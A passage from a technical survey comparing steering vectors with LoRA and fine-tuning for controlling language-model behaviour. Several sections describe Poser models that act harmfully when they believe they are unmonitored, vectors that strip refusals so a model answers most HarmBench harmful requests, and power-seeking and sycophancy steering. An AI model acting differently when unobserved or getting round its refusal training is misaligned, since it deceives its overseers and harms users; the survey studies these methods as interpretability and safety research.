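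Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and to 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to test it. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖v‖²/(s₊ + s₋)

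where s₊ and s₋ are the variances of the positive and negative activations, each summed over all coordinates. Across models, datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. Alignment did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 depending on the model.

In real models, alignment and the signal-to-noise ratio usually rise and fall together, but one can be high while the other is low. In the four-point example, both paired differences equal the vector, so alignment is 1, the maximum. The signal-to-noise ratio is 4/(100 + 100) = 0.02, because the second coordinate varies so much.

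Part of the correlation may reflect the length of the vector. A longer vector is a larger intervention at the same strength, and length also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Length can't be the whole explanation, because alignment doesn't depend on it and still predicts steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known direction for the behaviour. There, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. This suggests that when the ratio is low, the difference of means is a poor estimate of the behaviour's true direction.

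Both measures describe a whole dataset at a given layer. An experimenter could use them to decide against using a vector for some behaviour, but not to predict which questions a reasonably good vector will push in the wrong direction. The evidence is also correlational, and it comes only from difference-of-means vectors and multiple-choice questions.

### Does a behaviour have one direction?

All of these methods assume, as Turner and colleagues did, that a behaviour has roughly the same direction for every input. Braun and colleagues cite studies that found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. Extracted vectors also work on average for many other behaviours, which supports the assumption, at least as an approximation.

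Tan and colleagues point out that a steering vector may work on inputs similar to the examples that produced it and fail elsewhere, because a curved relationship looks straight over a short enough distance. To test this, they computed vectors with ordinary prompts and applied them after adding instructions for or against the behaviour. For example, they told the model that humans were watching it, then steered it towards believing that they weren't. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained easy with the altered ones (rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). But the effects were weaker on average, and vectors tended to transfer less well when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is a drawback because people mostly want steering to make a model do what it otherwise wouldn't.

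Vectors from different prompts can have low similarity and still reflect a single direction. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.07 can each have a similarity of 0.73 with a third direction halfway between them, so both could be imperfect estimates of that direction, with different errors. Braun's results for individual questions are harder to reconcile with a single direction. Vectors from different prompts tended to succeed on the same datasets, but often not on the same questions. Vectors from one kind of prompt tended to fail on questions where several others succeeded.

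The assumption looks weakest for datasets with low alignment, where different pairs of examples give very different directions. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent some of these behaviours linearly, or may represent what people consider one behaviour as several separate ones. Poor data could also explain the differences. None of these experiments tested whether a low-rank adapter would do better on the same datasets.

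### Sharp directions

Later layers can also turn a small error in a vector into a large change in the output. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) study this through curvature in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They pick a token that would begin the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define a loss L(v) as the average of −log p, where p is the probability of that token when the model runs with the vector v. The matrix of second derivatives of L gives the curvature of the loss in each direction. Curvature is large in *sharp* directions, where small changes to the vector can have large effects, and close to zero in *flat* directions.

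The study tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for 36 conditions in total. For each condition, it computed a difference-of-means vector from 20 pairs, estimated the curvature from 12 prompts, and tested on 100 more. By the study's measure, steering with only the part of the vector in the 15 sharpest directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition.

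A serious weakness of that measure is that it counts a reversal whenever the steered model gives the undesired token a higher probability than the desired one, even if the unsteered model did the same. Random vectors scored 60% to 86% in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions are above that range. The results are most convincing for refusal in Llama, where the rate was 100% at all three layers.

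Removing the sharp part from the full vector gives better evidence that the sharp part does harm. It made up about 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, yet removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions. On Mistral at layer 13, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Qwen, a vector meant to strengthen refusal had instead cut the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. Each figure comes from 50 responses. The vectors were also computed from 20 pairs, far fewer than Braun needed for a stable vector, so some of the benefit may come from removing noise that more examples would have averaged out.

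Azizi and colleagues argue that steering vectors fail because the model's response along sharp directions varies erratically between inputs. They show mathematically that the response is large on average, but not that it changes sign between inputs, which would be needed to explain the failures on individual inputs.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

A direction can separate two groups of activations very well and still be a poor choice for steering. Suppose the negative activations are (10, 10) and (−10, −10), and the positive ones are (12, 10) and (−8, −10). As before, the behaviour adds 2 to the first coordinate, but the unrelated variation now affects both coordinates. The difference of means, (2, 0), is a bad detector because it ranks the negative example (10, 10) above the positive example (−8, −10).

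The direction (1, −1) detects the behaviour perfectly in these examples. Taking the dot product with it subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the unrelated variation and gives 2 for both positive examples and 0 for both negative ones, so a probe would favour this direction. But adding (1, −1) to the negative example (10, 10) gives (11, 9), which also scores 2 but resembles neither positive example. Adding the difference of means instead gives (12, 10), which is one of the positive examples. The second coordinate helps to detect the behaviour, even though producing the behaviour requires changing only the first.

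Wu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their probe and their difference of means detected concepts about equally well (0.940 and 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference of means. Braun likewise found that in datasets that were hard to steer, a probe could completely separate the two groups even when they overlapped along the difference of means. This second result is less informative than it appears, because Braun tested the probe on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and when there are fewer points than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

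Detecting a property requires only the activations at one layer, but steering also depends on how later layers respond to the change. A property may be easy to detect along a direction that has little effect on those layers. Azizi and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a concept linearly and still be hard to steer towards it.

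## Directions trained on the model's output

An experimenter can train a steering vector on the model's output by choosing text that the model should produce, measuring how unlikely the steered model is to produce it, and adjusting the vector to make that text more likely. The model's weights stay frozen. Unlike extraction, this method accounts for how the later layers respond to the vector.

Contrastive activation addition records activations at the letter of the answer appended to a question. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that these activations may not represent what the model would go on to write. In their example, a question from the data for a wealth-seeking vector asks whether to claim some buried gold secretly or tell the authorities. When they appended the letter of the secretive answer and added the extracted vector,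 Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to advise against claiming the gold.

### How a gradient reaches the vector

The experimenter runs the model with h' = h + αv at the chosen layer and computes a *loss*, a number that is lower when the output is closer to the target. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the later layers to find the gradient g at each steered position. The entries of g show how much the loss would change for a small change in each entry of h'. Any change in v changes h' by α times as much, so the gradient for the vector is

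∇L(v) = α Σ g

where the sum runs over the steered positions. Each training step moves v a short distance in the opposite direction. The frozen weights help to determine g but receive no updates, and the layers before the chosen one need no backward pass.

Suppose that activations with and without a behaviour differ only in their first coordinate, by 2. The later layers ignore that coordinate and give the wanted token probability p = σ(3h₂), where h₂ is the second coordinate and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The difference of means, (2, 0), separates the two groups perfectly, but adding it to an activation does not change the output. At the activation (1, 0), p is 0.5 and the gradient of −log p is (0, −1.5). One gradient descent step of size 0.2 gives the steering vector v = (0, 0.3), and adding v raises p to 0.71.

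### Training objectives

Write p(y | x; v) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x when v is added, and p(y | x; 0) for the unsteered model's probability. The *language-modelling loss* on a target response y is

L(v) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁; v)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the next one. This objective needs examples of the behaviour but no examples of its opposite. Gröger and colleagues get their examples of traits from the model itself. They add a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in French, collect the answers, and train vectors to reproduce them without the system prompt.

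A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will show the behaviour, so Gröger and colleagues evaluate newly generated text. When they trained one model to talk like a pirate, the LoRA's loss on held-out answers eventually rose, while the loss for constant vectors fell slowly and levelled off. The LoRA still scored slightly higher than the vectors on generated answers.

*Reward maximisation* needs no target responses, only a way to score what the model writes. The objective is to maximise

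J(v) = E[R(x, y)]

where y is a response sampled from the steered model and R is its score, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient is E[R(x, y) ∇log p(y | x; v)], which an experimenter can estimate from samples. Each step makes high-scoring responses more likely. If none of the samples is ever correct, the estimate is always zero and the vector never changes, so the model must already succeed occasionally. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained vectors for mathematics by reinforcement learning.

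*Bi-directional preference optimisation*, or BiPO, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, y₊ with the behaviour and y₋ with its opposite. Cao and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Let d be either 1 or −1, chosen at random at each training step, and write

G(y) = log p(y | x; dv) − log p(y | x; 0)

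for the amount by which steering raises the log-probability of y. The loss is the average of

−log σ(dβ[G(y₊) − G(y₋)])

where β is a constant that controls how far the steered model moves from the original. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding v favours y₊ over y₋. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting v favours y₋ over y₊. The same vector therefore has to work in both directions.

*Reference-free preference steering*, or RePS, comes from Wu and colleagues' *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. It also uses pairs, but here y₋ is an ordinary response that lacks the target concept. For positive steering, training increases

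Δ⁺ = (β⁺/n₊) log p(y₊ | x; αv) − (1/n₋) log p(y₋ | x; αv)

where n₊ and n₋ are the lengths of the responses in tokens. The weight β⁺ is log p(y₋ | x; 0) − log p(y₊ | x; 0), or 1 if that is larger, so y₊ gets more weight the less likely it was to begin with.

For negative steering, RePS replaces subtraction with *nulling*:

h' = h − [max(0, h·v)/‖v‖²] v

Nulling removes the activation h's component along v if that component is positive, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. With v = (2, 0), nulling turns (3, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves (−3, 1) as it is, whereas subtracting v gives (1, 1) and (−5, 1). Training also increases Δ⁻, which has the same form as Δ⁺ but swaps the two responses and uses nulling instead of addition. The full loss is the average of −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻).

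Adding the vector should produce the concept, and removing its direction, called nulling, should restore the ordinary response. Nulling depends on the input, so it isn't strictly a steering-vector method. Wu and colleagues used nulling only during training and subtracted the vector instead when they tested suppression.

They also draw the strength α at random during training, from ten values between 2 and 20 for the Gemma-2 models and between 20 and 200 for the larger Gemma-3 models. Activations in the residual stream can be very large, and without α the vector itself would have to grow to match them. Scores varied much less across training settings when the strength was sampled.

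### When the target response is improbable

Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO is poorly suited to eliciting outputs that the unsteered model is very unlikely to produce, because it uses the unsteered model as a reference and keeps the steered model close to it. Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to a programming question is one such output.

BiPO's loss can be close to zero while the model still strongly favours the ordinary response. Suppose that the target response y₊ and the ordinary response y₋ are both 100 tokens long, and that the unsteered model gives them log-probabilities of −200 and −50. After some training, the vector has raised the first to −150 and left the second unchanged. BiPO's loss depends only on the improvement over the unsteered model, which is 50. With β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues used, the loss is −log σ(5), or about 0.007, so training has little left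 to reduce. Yet the ordinary response is still e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the target. In RePS, β⁺ is 150 and Δ⁺ is −224.5, so the loss is still about 224 and its gradient remains strong.

The unsteered model still determines β⁺, so RePS is not entirely "reference-free". In this example, the gradient gives the target response 150 times as much weight as the ordinary one, so the RePS loss for positive steering is close to the language-modelling loss multiplied by a large factor.

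BiPO did far worse than both other objectives in Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2, which fits their argument. But they trained BiPO only at strength 1 and the others at sampled strengths, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the reference. Cao and colleagues designed BiPO for changes such as making a model more power-seeking, where the target responses may be much more probable than in these tests.

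### One vector or one per layer

Papers use "steering vector" both for one vector at one layer and for a set of vectors across the whole model. Cao and colleagues train one vector at one layer, and so do Wu and colleagues. Gröger and colleagues train a *shift adapter*, which adds a separate vector bₗ after every layer l, at every token position:

hₗ' = hₗ + bₗ

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* also uses one vector per layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a single vector has 2,304 entries and a shift adapter has 59,904.

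A shift adapter can do anything a single vector can, because its other vectors can be zero. It can also do more, since each vector acts on activations that earlier vectors and layers have already changed. If a shift adapter succeeds at a task, constant vectors are enough for that task, but a single vector at one layer may not be.

### Training on a single example

Subramani and colleagues had fitted each vector to reproduce a single sentence. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) asked whether a vector trained on one prompt would change a model's behaviour on others. They trained each vector to maximise the probability of a chosen text after the prompt (*promotion*), to minimise it (*suppression*), or to raise the probability of one text while lowering that of another.

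One test used a model from Poser, a collection that Clymer and colleagues built to study models that fake good behaviour. This model chooses a harmful action when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it, and a harmless one otherwise. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector at layer 10, on a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of harmful choices to harmless ones. Adding it also had the unwanted effect of switching 15.9% of harmful choices to harmless ones.

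Clymer and colleagues had extracted a vector using only prompts on which the model behaved well. The vector elicited the harmful action both when they added it and when they subtracted it. Training on one example is most useful when a developer suspects a hidden behaviour but has no examples of it, and so no contrast from which to extract a vector. Training requires only one ordinary prompt and a guess at what the bad response would be. The guess is easy in Poser, where the model chooses between two options, but it could be much harder for a behaviour that nobody has seen.

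The results depended heavily on the training prompt. Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors to stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests. With the best vector, the model gave harmful answers to 96.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, but only three vectors exceeded 70%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they trained one vector to make a compliant opening phrase more likely and tuned it on a handful of separate requests. It worked on 93.1% of the test requests, while starting the model's reply with a similar phrase worked on only 30%, so the vector's effect went well beyond the opening words. A few validation prompts may therefore be enough to find a good vector, though the best result out of 24 overstates what a single attempt would achieve.

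A vector can also satisfy its training objective without changing the behaviour the experimenter wanted to change. If Gemma-2-2B's reply begins by calling Einstein a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and correct itself. Vectors trained to suppress this reaction removed the phrase, but the model still switched to the correct facts. The effect can be too broad as well. The follow-up post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector trained on a single input also made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely.

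### Is a trained vector just fine-tuning?

Training a vector uses the same kinds of data, losses and optimisers as fine-tuning, and the trained vector is mathematically a new bias. One could therefore argue that the vector has taught the model the behaviour, just as fine-tuning might. The main reply is that a constant vector is a very restricted kind of fine-tuning. It is the same for every input, so the frozen model must compute any difference between its answers to two inputs.

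Gröger and colleagues tested how much this restricts what training can achieve. They trained shift adapters on six rules for sorting lists of made-up words into three classes, in four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They also fitted linear classifiers to the unmodified models' activations to check whether the models already represented the answer. When the class depended on the first letter or the number of words, both the classifiers and the shift adapters did well. When it depended on the number of letters or vowels, both stayed near chance. A rank-64 LoRA partly learned the vowel rule in the two models where they tried it, scoring 0.55 and 0.52, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for the shift adapter's constant vectors and 0.33 for chance.

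Constant vectors can store new information. Shift adapters, which add constant vectors, could recall about 200 entries when trained on tables of arbitrary data, while a rank-1 LoRA recalled 95% of a 500-entry table. Training on some entries did not help with entries left out of training. After training on 8 of a table's 26 keys, a shift adapter correctly answered 28% of queries about those keys and 0.1% of queries about the rest. By contrast, training on a few examples of a trait such as answering in French did carry over to new prompts, where 8 examples gave 59% of the improvement that 80 examples gave.

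A test on new prompts can still be misleading if the prompts are too similar to the training examples. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained one vector, added at the last prompt token, on 48,000 examples of a numerical prediction task. The vector explained about 39% of the variance on new inputs of the same kind but failed on perturbed inputs, where the study's student model still did better than predicting the average.

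### What a trained vector reveals about the model

A difference of means is easy to interpret, at least in principle, because the examples used to compute it are known. Training guarantees only that a vector reduces the loss. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors trained on different prompts had very low cosine similarity, even when they served the same purpose, so none of them is the model's only direction for that behaviour. The loss did not increase along the straight line between two of their refusal vectors. Similarly, Gröger and colleagues found that the weakest point on the line between two shift adapters trained from different random seeds typically kept 99% of the improvement. Apparently, many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, and they lie in a connected region.

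Researchers can compare and inspect trained vectors in the same ways as extracted ones. Wu and colleagues found that RePS and the language-modelling loss gave similar directions for the same concept, perhaps because positive steering under RePS gives so much weight to the target response. The two objectives also gave similar results under the *logit lens*, which converts a vector directly into scores for output tokens. The vectors differed more at excessive strengths, where those from the language-modelling loss mostly made the model repeat words, while those from RePS still produced recognisable phrases.

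A shift adapter is harder to interpret because it has dozens of vectors whose effects interact. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on the 500 AXBENCH concepts and then used them to detect the same concepts in text. The adapters steered almost as well as LoRAs, but they scored 0.571 at detection, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.686 for LoRAs. Vectors that do one of these tasks well may do the other badly.

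## What makes a comparison between the two fair

The setup of an experiment can determine whether a steering vector or an adapter performs better. A fair test therefore takes a *matched comparison*, which tests both methods on the same target, with comparable data, tuning effort and evaluation. Ratings compiled from separate papers are a poor substitute. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering and LoRA on eight criteria, including data efficiency, specificity and reversibility, according to what the literature on each method commonly reports, but they warn that methods with similar ratings may still differ substantially in accuracy.

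### What to hold equal

| Hold equal | Which method gains if it is unequal |
|---|---|
| Target | The method trained for the behaviour that the test scores. A target that needs the same push on every input also hides the adapter's main advantage. |
| Training examples | The method with more of them. Equal but very small sets tend to favour the vector, which has fewer numbers to fit. |
| Objective | The vector, if it comes from contrasting pairs while the adapter sees only one side of each pair. The adapter, if it trains on the kind of output that the test scores while the vector comes from recorded activations. |
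| Tuning effort | Usually the vector, because trying another strength takes one evaluation, while trying another learning rate takes a new training run. |
| Layers touched | Usually the adapter, which changes many layers while the vector changes one. |
| Side effects | The method that does more damage, often a vector whose strength the experimenter chose for the target alone. |
| Evaluation prompts | Usually the adapter, if the prompts share a format with the training data that it can learn to rely on. |
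| Judge | A vector at high strength, if the judge scores the behaviour and ignores whether the reply makes sense. |

A fair comparison may need different settings for each method. A learning rate that suits a vector may be far too high for an adapter, so it is fairer to give each method the same number of attempts at finding a good one. The experimenter should choose among those attempts using questions kept out of the final test, as AXBENCH does with steering strengths. Using the same number of layers for both methods can also be unfair, because a method designed to add one vector may do harm when applied at every layer.

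Side effects are the hardest thing to equalise, because either method can change the target behaviour more if the experimenter accepts more side effects. Suppose a vector raises a behaviour by 30 points and lowers general accuracy by 20, while an adapter raises the behaviour by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 5. Neither is clearly better on these results. To compare them, the experimenter needs to reduce the vector's strength until it also lowers accuracy by 5 points, then measure the behaviour again.

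### The sycophancy dispute

The 2023 forum post *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* prompted an early argument about whether steering adds anything to fine-tuning. It reported that a sycophancy vector could make Llama-2-7B-Chat agree with users more or less readily, even though Meta had already trained the model on human feedback. In the comments, Alex Turner, first author of the activation addition paper, wrote that the reduction in sycophancy went "beyond whatever was achieved with Meta's finetuning". Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, asked how anyone could know that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. He guessed that Meta had never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would eliminate it.

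Greenblatt objected that the two methods had different targets, since the vector came from sycophancy data and Meta's training probably did not use such data. Turner later explained that he meant only that steering improved on whatever Meta had done. He also predicted that steering would still help after fine-tuning aimed at the same behaviour.

Panickssery and colleagues then compared steering with supervised fine-tuning directly. In the version of the test debated on the forum, both methods learned from the same multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning could change only layer 15, where the vector was added. The models then answered new questions in their own words, without seeing any options, and the language model Claude 2 judged whether each reply was sycophantic. These were the rates of sycophantic replies:

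| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Turner's prediction held for increasing sycophancy. The vector alone raised the rate by 14 points and fine-tuning alone by 4.5, while the two together raised it by 24.5, more than the sum. Steering showed no added benefit for reducing sycophancy, which had started the argument. Fine-tuning cut the rate to 2%, and subtracting the vector as well left it at 2%.

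Turner replied that both methods had brought sycophancy close to zero, so the test could not have shown an added benefit, and he offered to run it on harder questions. The starting rate of 8% left little room for improvement. The system prompt in every condition included an instruction to be "honest", which probably helped keep that rate low.

The training format also favoured the vector. The fine-tuned models learned their task, picking the trained answer on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions, but the test measured something else. Fine-tuning on a single letter also has less effect as the model becomes more confident in that letter. If the model gives the letter probability p, the gradient of −log p with respect to the letter's raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The difference of means doesn't shrink in this way, because it uses the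 activations at both letters, however confident the model is.

The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that the steering vector carried over from answer letters to open-ended replies better than fine-tuning did when the aim was more sycophancy. Turner considered this a real advantage of steering, and it is one over fine-tuning on answer letters. But an operator who wanted less sycophantic replies would more naturally fine-tune on replies. Commenters suggested doing this, or using direct preference optimisation on the contrasting pairs.

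Scoring only sycophancy also misses whether a model has started contradicting users who are right, since a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) later found that contrastive activation addition reduced accuracy when the user was right, whereas steering towards personas marked by doubt or scrutiny preserved it. The forum test doesn't show whether fine-tuning has the same fault.

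### Scaling an adapter after training

In 2024, Cao and colleagues trained a BiPO vector and a low-rank adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of responses, one seeking power and the other declining it. They used direct preference optimisation for the adapter. GPT-4 then rated replies to 100 open-ended questions for power-seeking on a scale of 1 to 4. Both methods learned from full replies, and the test scored full replies too, so in this respect the comparison is better matched than the sycophancy test.

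Cao and colleagues varied the behaviour by multiplying the vector by different strengths and rescaling the trained adapter's weights in the same way. The vector covered a much wider range of scores. They concluded that changing the sign and size of a fine-tuned adapter's weights does not give an operator this kind of control.

However, only the vector was trained to work with its sign reversed. BiPO randomly flips the vector's sign during training, so about half of the training went into making −v suppress power-seeking. The adapter was trained only at its normal scale, with the power-seeking response always preferred. Replacing BA with −BA reverses what the adapter adds at a matrix for a given input, but the later layers are nonlinear, and the training did not check whether the reversed adapter would make the model decline power. An operator who wanted an adapter to do that could train a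 second one on the same pairs with the preferences swapped, or apply BiPO's random sign to BA during training, but the comparison included neither option.

Cao and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally. They trained the vector for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and the adapter for 2. With 642 power-seeking training examples in batches of four, that is about 3,200 steps for the vector and 320 for the adapter, whose learning rate was warming up for the first 100. Two epochs may be enough for a rank-8 adapter, which has many more parameters than the vector, but they report trying different layers and training lengths only for the vector. They also tested general knowledge only with vectors. Accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, was 45.9% without steering, 45.8% with the power-seeking vector added and 45.4% with it subtracted.

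The comparison fairly tests whether one ordinary adapter can also be used to adjust the intensity of a behaviour, which is useful to an operator who wants several intensities from a single training run. But it is a poor test of how far an adapter can raise or lower power-seeking, because the adapter was not trained for the lower half of the range.

### Truthfulness and general ability

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports a result in which LoRA does worse than steering vectors on both the target behaviour and general ability. The vectors are added to attention queries instead of the residual stream. The attention score between a token with query q and another with key k is q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of q and k, and a higher score means more attention. Adding λr to the query, where r is a difference of means and λ is the steering strength,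 changes the score by λ(r·k)/√d. This moves attention towards tokens whose keys point along r, possibly at the expense of tokens that the model needs. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking replied that an arithmetic question didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

SKOP finds the directions that best separate the keys of heavily attended tokens from the keys of other tokens. It then removes those directions from r in the 20% of attention heads where they matter most. The LoRA used for comparison had rank 16 and α = 32, and modified the query and key matrices in every layer. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and general ability is the average score on four benchmarks covering instruction following, science, common sense and arithmetic.

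| Method | TruthfulQA | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.1 | 1.83 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 2.31 | 34.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 2.49 | 20.3 |
| Query vectors without SKOP | 66.1 | 2.55 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 2.51 | 55.5 |

SKOP beat LoRA on every measure in the table, but the two plain vector methods lost more general ability than LoRA did. The table therefore supports SKOP's correction rather than steering vectors in general. The plain vectors may also be better than these results suggest, because Luo and colleagues chose each strength to maximise the target score alone and applied contrastive activation addition at every layer, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at only one layer.

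To find the directions to remove, SKOP also used 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks that LoRA did not have. A quarter of them came from GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark that was also one of the four tests of general ability. This overlap explains little of the result, because SKOP still averaged 52.4 when all its calibration examples came from instruction data. It matters more that the examples served to protect general ability, since a matched LoRA could have had ordinary tasks mixed into its training data for the same purpose.

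Luo and colleagues also varied the number of TruthfulQA examples. SKOP stayed well ahead of LoRA on the target at every size, while LoRA's general ability fell steadily with more examples. They limit their conclusion to the small contrastive datasets typical of steering, and say the comparison is not exhaustive. They don't report LoRA's learning rate, number of epochs or loss, which makes the decline hard to interpret. If the number of epochs was fixed, for example, more data also meant more training steps, which could have caused the decline.

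The adapter shows signs of poor tuning. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, LoRA raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 75.0%, compared with 84.2% for SKOP. LoRA's arithmetic score, averaged over the steering tasks, fell from 75.2% to 29.0%. A bad learning rate could explain this small gain and large loss as easily as a limitation of LoRA could. The gap between LoRA and SKOP on the target behaviour was also smaller in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where LoRA scored 70.8 on open-ended TruthfulQA and SKOP scored 74.8. Three of the other steering methods scored below LoRA there.

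The result may not hold for larger datasets. The version of TruthfulQA in the study has 791 questions, too few to show what an adapter would do with thousands. More data might help LoRA catch up on the target behaviour, since it has more parameters to fit, but it might also further reduce the model's general ability if the decline continued and the training included nothing to prevent it.

### Questions to ask of a comparison

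- Did both methods learn from the kind of output that the test scores?
- Did they have the same examples, including any that served only to protect general ability?
- How many settings did the experimenters try for each method, and on which questions did they pick the best?
- Did they use each method as its designers intended, or did they add vectors at extra layers or run an adapter at a scale it never trained at?
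- How much general ability did each method lose at the strength that produced its best target score?
- Did the unmodified model's score leave enough room for the two methods to differ?

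## Inducing a concept, style or character trait

AXBENCH tests how well steering vectors, adapters and prompts work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each of four layers (10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B) from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. Many of the concepts are narrow, and closer to a topic or a kind of word than to a character trait. The difference-of-means method uses all 144 training examples for a concept, while LoRA and full fine-tuning use only the 72 that include it.

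### Scores on AXBENCH

A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well it includes the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks for a pancake recipe. A fluent reply that describes the bridge and gives no recipe gets c = 2, i = 0 and f = 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. If the reply included half a recipe, so that i = 1, it would score 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0, so a low average can mean either that a method ruined the replies or that it did almost nothing.

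The vectors have a small advantage, because each gets a strength tuned to the concept on separate instructions, while LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting have no such setting in this test. These are the average overall scores:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
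| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Trained vector, ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Trained vector, language-modelling loss | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

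Prompting has the best average, and LoRA scores more than twice as high as the best extracted vector. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. But two trained vectors in the table average 0.543 and 0.026, even though both methods add one vector at one layer with a constant strength at test time.

The lower-scoring vector was trained with the plain language-modelling loss and always added at strength 1. The test then multiplied it by strengths that depended on the largest activations along it, and a vector trained only at strength 1 may do badly at others. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, keeps the vector at length 1. During training, it sets the strength by averaging the k largest dot products between the vector and the activations in each text, so the vector is trained to detect the concept as well as produce it.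 ReFT-r1 matched LoRA at layer 10 of the 2B model and slightly beat it at layer 20 of the 9B model.

### Better training for the same vector

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues reused the AXBENCH concepts and trained vectors and adapters with three objectives: BiPO, the language-modelling loss and RePS. The vector acts at one layer, while the LoRA has rank 4 and acts at four layers. They varied the strength of both during training with the language-modelling loss and RePS, and both could use the best strength at test time. Each combination of method and objective got the same number of tuning runs, 72 for the Gemma-2 models and 168 for the larger Gemma-3 models.

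| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
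| LoRA, language-modelling loss | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the Gemma-3 tests used 100 concepts and allowed much longer replies.

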